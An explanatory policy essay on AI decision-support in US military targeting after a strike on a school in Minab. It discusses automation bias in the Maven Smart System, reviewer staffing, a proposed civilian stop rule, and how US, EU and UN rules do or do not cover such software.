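Brian Hudson's opinion article *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) notes that the Red Cross has recommended reviews after operations, and retesting or suspending AI systems when concerns arise about their reliability, safety or legal compliance.

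Armies tend to investigate strikes that cause an outcry, which are a poor sample for learning how often reviewers skip the photograph. To measure that, they would have to examine approvals chosen at random, including uneventful ones. Staff may also adapt to what the log measures. If it counts opened photographs, for example, some may open every photograph without looking at it.

The findings then have to reach the people who approve targets. After Minab, only a few officers reportedly saw what investigators had learned from interviews.

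Hudson wants Congress to go further and create a "civilian stop rule". Credible evidence of grave civilian harm would trigger a temporary suspension of the AI system in comparable missions, an independent review of the data and the approval process, and a public explanation. The rule is based on the error budget in software engineering, under which a company stops releasing new versions once failures exceed an agreed level.

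The independent review and the public explanation are the strongest parts of this proposal. Suspending the software alone could leave the main fault in place. If Central Command had switched off Maven after Minab and kept attacking at the same rate, staff would have built target lists by hand from the same outdated database. A pause in attacks on similar targets would have given analysts time to recheck the records.

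### What Central Command changed after Minab

Central Command has since strengthened its process for reviewing and updating planned targets before a strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. The command also added more open-source intelligence to give analysts a clearer picture of civilian activity near a target.

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir also made dozens of changes to the Maven Smart System. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts work out whether a building's use is military or civilian. Before the strike, some staff had reportedly assumed it already flagged such problems.

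The argument for more automated checking is mainly about volume. A few analysts can't reopen thousands of old records in the days before a campaign, but software can compare every record with recent images and public websites, and repeat the comparison on the morning of the attack. In Minab, the school's website and the satellite images were public, and a check that used them would have had a good chance of raising a doubt.

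The objection to anomaly flags is that they give people another aid to trust too much. Reviewers who know that Maven now flags anomalies have less reason to look for them themselves, and a target without a flag will seem more thoroughly checked.

Software can catch more outdated records than staff do and still miss some that staff would have caught. Suppose that 100 records are out of date, that staff alone would catch 40 of them, and that the new software catches 70. Even if staff stop checking altogether, the number missed falls from 60 to 30. If they keep checking as before, they might catch 12 of those 30. The records the software misses will mostly be for sites with no website and no visible change, such as a clinic that moved into an unaltered barracks last month, and nobody will be looking for those if staff have stopped checking.

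On these invented figures, the software is worth having. It makes sense to test the objection by planting cases of the kind the software can't detect, which would show whether reviewers had stopped looking.

A more basic limit is that Maven cannot correct the military's authoritative databases, as Pentagon officials acknowledge. When it flags an inconsistency, someone still has to get the correction to the people who maintain the record. That step failed in 2019, when an analyst's note about Minab never reached the target database. If that step fails again, one analyst may drop the target while the false record remains for the next person who searches the database. A target with an unresolved anomaly should therefore stay off the strike list until a named analyst has confirmed or corrected the record.

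It also needs to be clear who is responsible when the new check misses something. Palantir's spokesperson denied that the company was responsible for identifying flaws in the intelligence, but its product now does part of that job. Some defence officials and outside experts still fear that bad intelligence will lead to more deadly errors.

### Fewer people to do the checking

All of these measures need staff, and the United States has cut the staff who specialised in protecting civilians. In 2022, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin approved a plan that created a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence and placed specialists in the military commands. Later cuts by his successor, Pete Hegseth, reportedly left Central Command with one full-time specialist instead of ten, though its spokesman disputed this.

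If ten specialists had shared 340 targets a day, each would have had about 14 minutes per target in an eight-hour shift, and one specialist working alone would have had 85 seconds. In practice they did not have to review every target, but they also did slower work that is not included in any daily figure.

Automation is unlikely to make up for this soon. Somebody has to investigate each record that Maven flags as anomalous, so better automated checks will increase the demand for such staff, at least until the backlog of old records is cleared.

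### Which rules bind, and which cover advisory software

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to verify targets whatever tools they use, but it does not mention automated aids. Four newer texts deal more directly with human judgement or automation bias.

| Text | Is it binding? | Does it cover decision-support systems? |
|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023 edition) | Yes, within the Department of Defense, which can revise it | Generally not, unless they are part of a weapon system |
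| Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy (2023) | No | Yes |
| Draft text of the UN expert group on autonomous weapons | No | No |
| Article 14 of the EU AI Act (2024) | Yes | Yes, for high-risk civilian uses, but not for systems used exclusively by the military |

The only one of these that covers military decision-support systems is the Political Declaration, which is voluntary.

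The US Department of Defense issued the directive *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The department says the 2023 edition requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and to have performed reliably under realistic conditions. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons.

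The directive was not meant to govern all military AI. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the revision at the Pentagon and co-wrote the paper on the aircraft experiments, told reporters that autonomous weapons are "certainly not synonymous with artificial intelligence" (Breaking Defense, 2023). A program that puts the port-town block on a target list does not fire anything, so the directive's tests and senior reviews would not normally apply to it.

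The 2023 wording may no longer be current. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required a yearly review after that.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the update should treat software that selects targets and directs weapons as a weapon system in its own right. But its proposed definition covers only software that can select and engage targets "without further intervention by a human operator". Software that needs a commander's approval for each strike could therefore fall outside the definition, even if the commander approves every strike. The paper also aims mainly to help American forces adopt autonomy faster, rather than to protect commanders from bad advice.

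**Bills in Congress.** Two drafts of the annual defence bill from the summer of 2026 come closer to covering such software. The Senate committee's version would make "appropriate levels of human judgment" a legal requirement, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* adds that this version would forbid the military to use AI to plan attacks without such judgement, but does not explain what that judgement would involve. Without a definition, a commander who approves a strike 20 seconds after reading the word "barracks" might meet the requirement.

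The House committee's version, as Hudson describes it, would extend the Pentagon's AI policy to software that helps with or significantly affects planning, target development, the choice of weapons or advice to attack. This would clearly include Maven. How much it would protect a school depends on what the extended policy requires.

The Political Declaration, a voluntary declaration that the United States launched in 2023, calls on states to train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits, partly to reduce automation bias. It does not specify how much training is enough or how to test whether it has worked. Human Rights Watch criticises the declaration and similar texts for their abstract language of "responsibility", which it thinks may obscure duties that states already have under international law.

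A United Nations group of government experts has worked for years on a draft about autonomous weapons, known as the rolling text. Kahn notes that this draft also refers to automation bias. The group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

The convention's review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the participants agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed starting negotiations on a rulebook. Activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that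 people could view it more pessimistically.

Even a strong agreement on autonomous weapons might not have helped in Minab, where people approved the target. Blanchard and Bruun describe three options for decision-support systems: adding them to the existing talks on autonomous weapons, starting a separate process, or giving them no special treatment. The outcome in Geneva is an argument against the first option, because the existing talks have struggled to agree even on autonomous weapons. But a separate process would take time to set up, and the same military powers could resist it.

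The EU AI Act is the most specific law on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse the system's output. For some systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

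That last rule is close to the independent second check described above, but Article 2 excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act therefore does not require anyone to confirm such a system's identification of a building as a barracks, although it may require two people at a civilian agency to confirm a face. Another weakness is that Article 14 obliges providers to make it possible for users to be aware of automation bias, which is much easier to demonstrate than whether users catch errors.

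### The proposed moratorium and the government's replies

Human Rights Watch wants an immediate moratorium on using any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions". It would last until states ensure, among other things, that the systems do not use unreliable data and are predictable, explainable and traceable, and that people make informed and deliberate decisions. The organisation also wants governments to disclose immediately AI's role in their use of force.

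The case for a moratorium is strongest where AI generates more targets than people can review. It is weaker for the old record, which would have been just as wrong on a list that analysts compiled by hand. The wording also leaves unclear whether a moratorium would cover a tool that searches for schools and can only stop an attack. Such a tool is arguably not the "basis" of a targeting decision, and banning it could lead to deaths. Human Rights Watch could remove the doubt by explicitly exempting such tools.

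American officials say that people remain in charge. A Defense Department official told NOTUS that the military ensures "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", and that responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool rests with the operator and the chain of command, not with the software. Admiral Cooper of Central Command promised that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", DefenseScoop reported. He also praised AI tools for doing in seconds work that once took hours or days.

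These statements address the fear that a machine will decide to attack on its own, but not whether the person who decides has good information or enough time to question it. Kahn, who favours military use of AI, thinks the phrase "human in the loop" creates a false sense of security. Human control can even make things worse. The US Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch because the flight computer does better without them. For protected sites, a human check is useful only if the person can notice something the software has missed.

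Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth asking for more detail about the plans for the directive and had received no reply when NOTUS published its article. In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) proposed questions for defence officials about the use of AI in targeting and the protections against civilian harm.

An informative answer on those subjects would include numbers. Congress could ask how many targets on the first day's list in Iran had expired records, how many of those an officer approved anyway, and how long the median approval took. It could also ask how many schools planted among the targets as a test went unnoticed by reviewers in the last exercise, if one has been held. The department could give most of these figures to a committee in closed session without revealing any targets.
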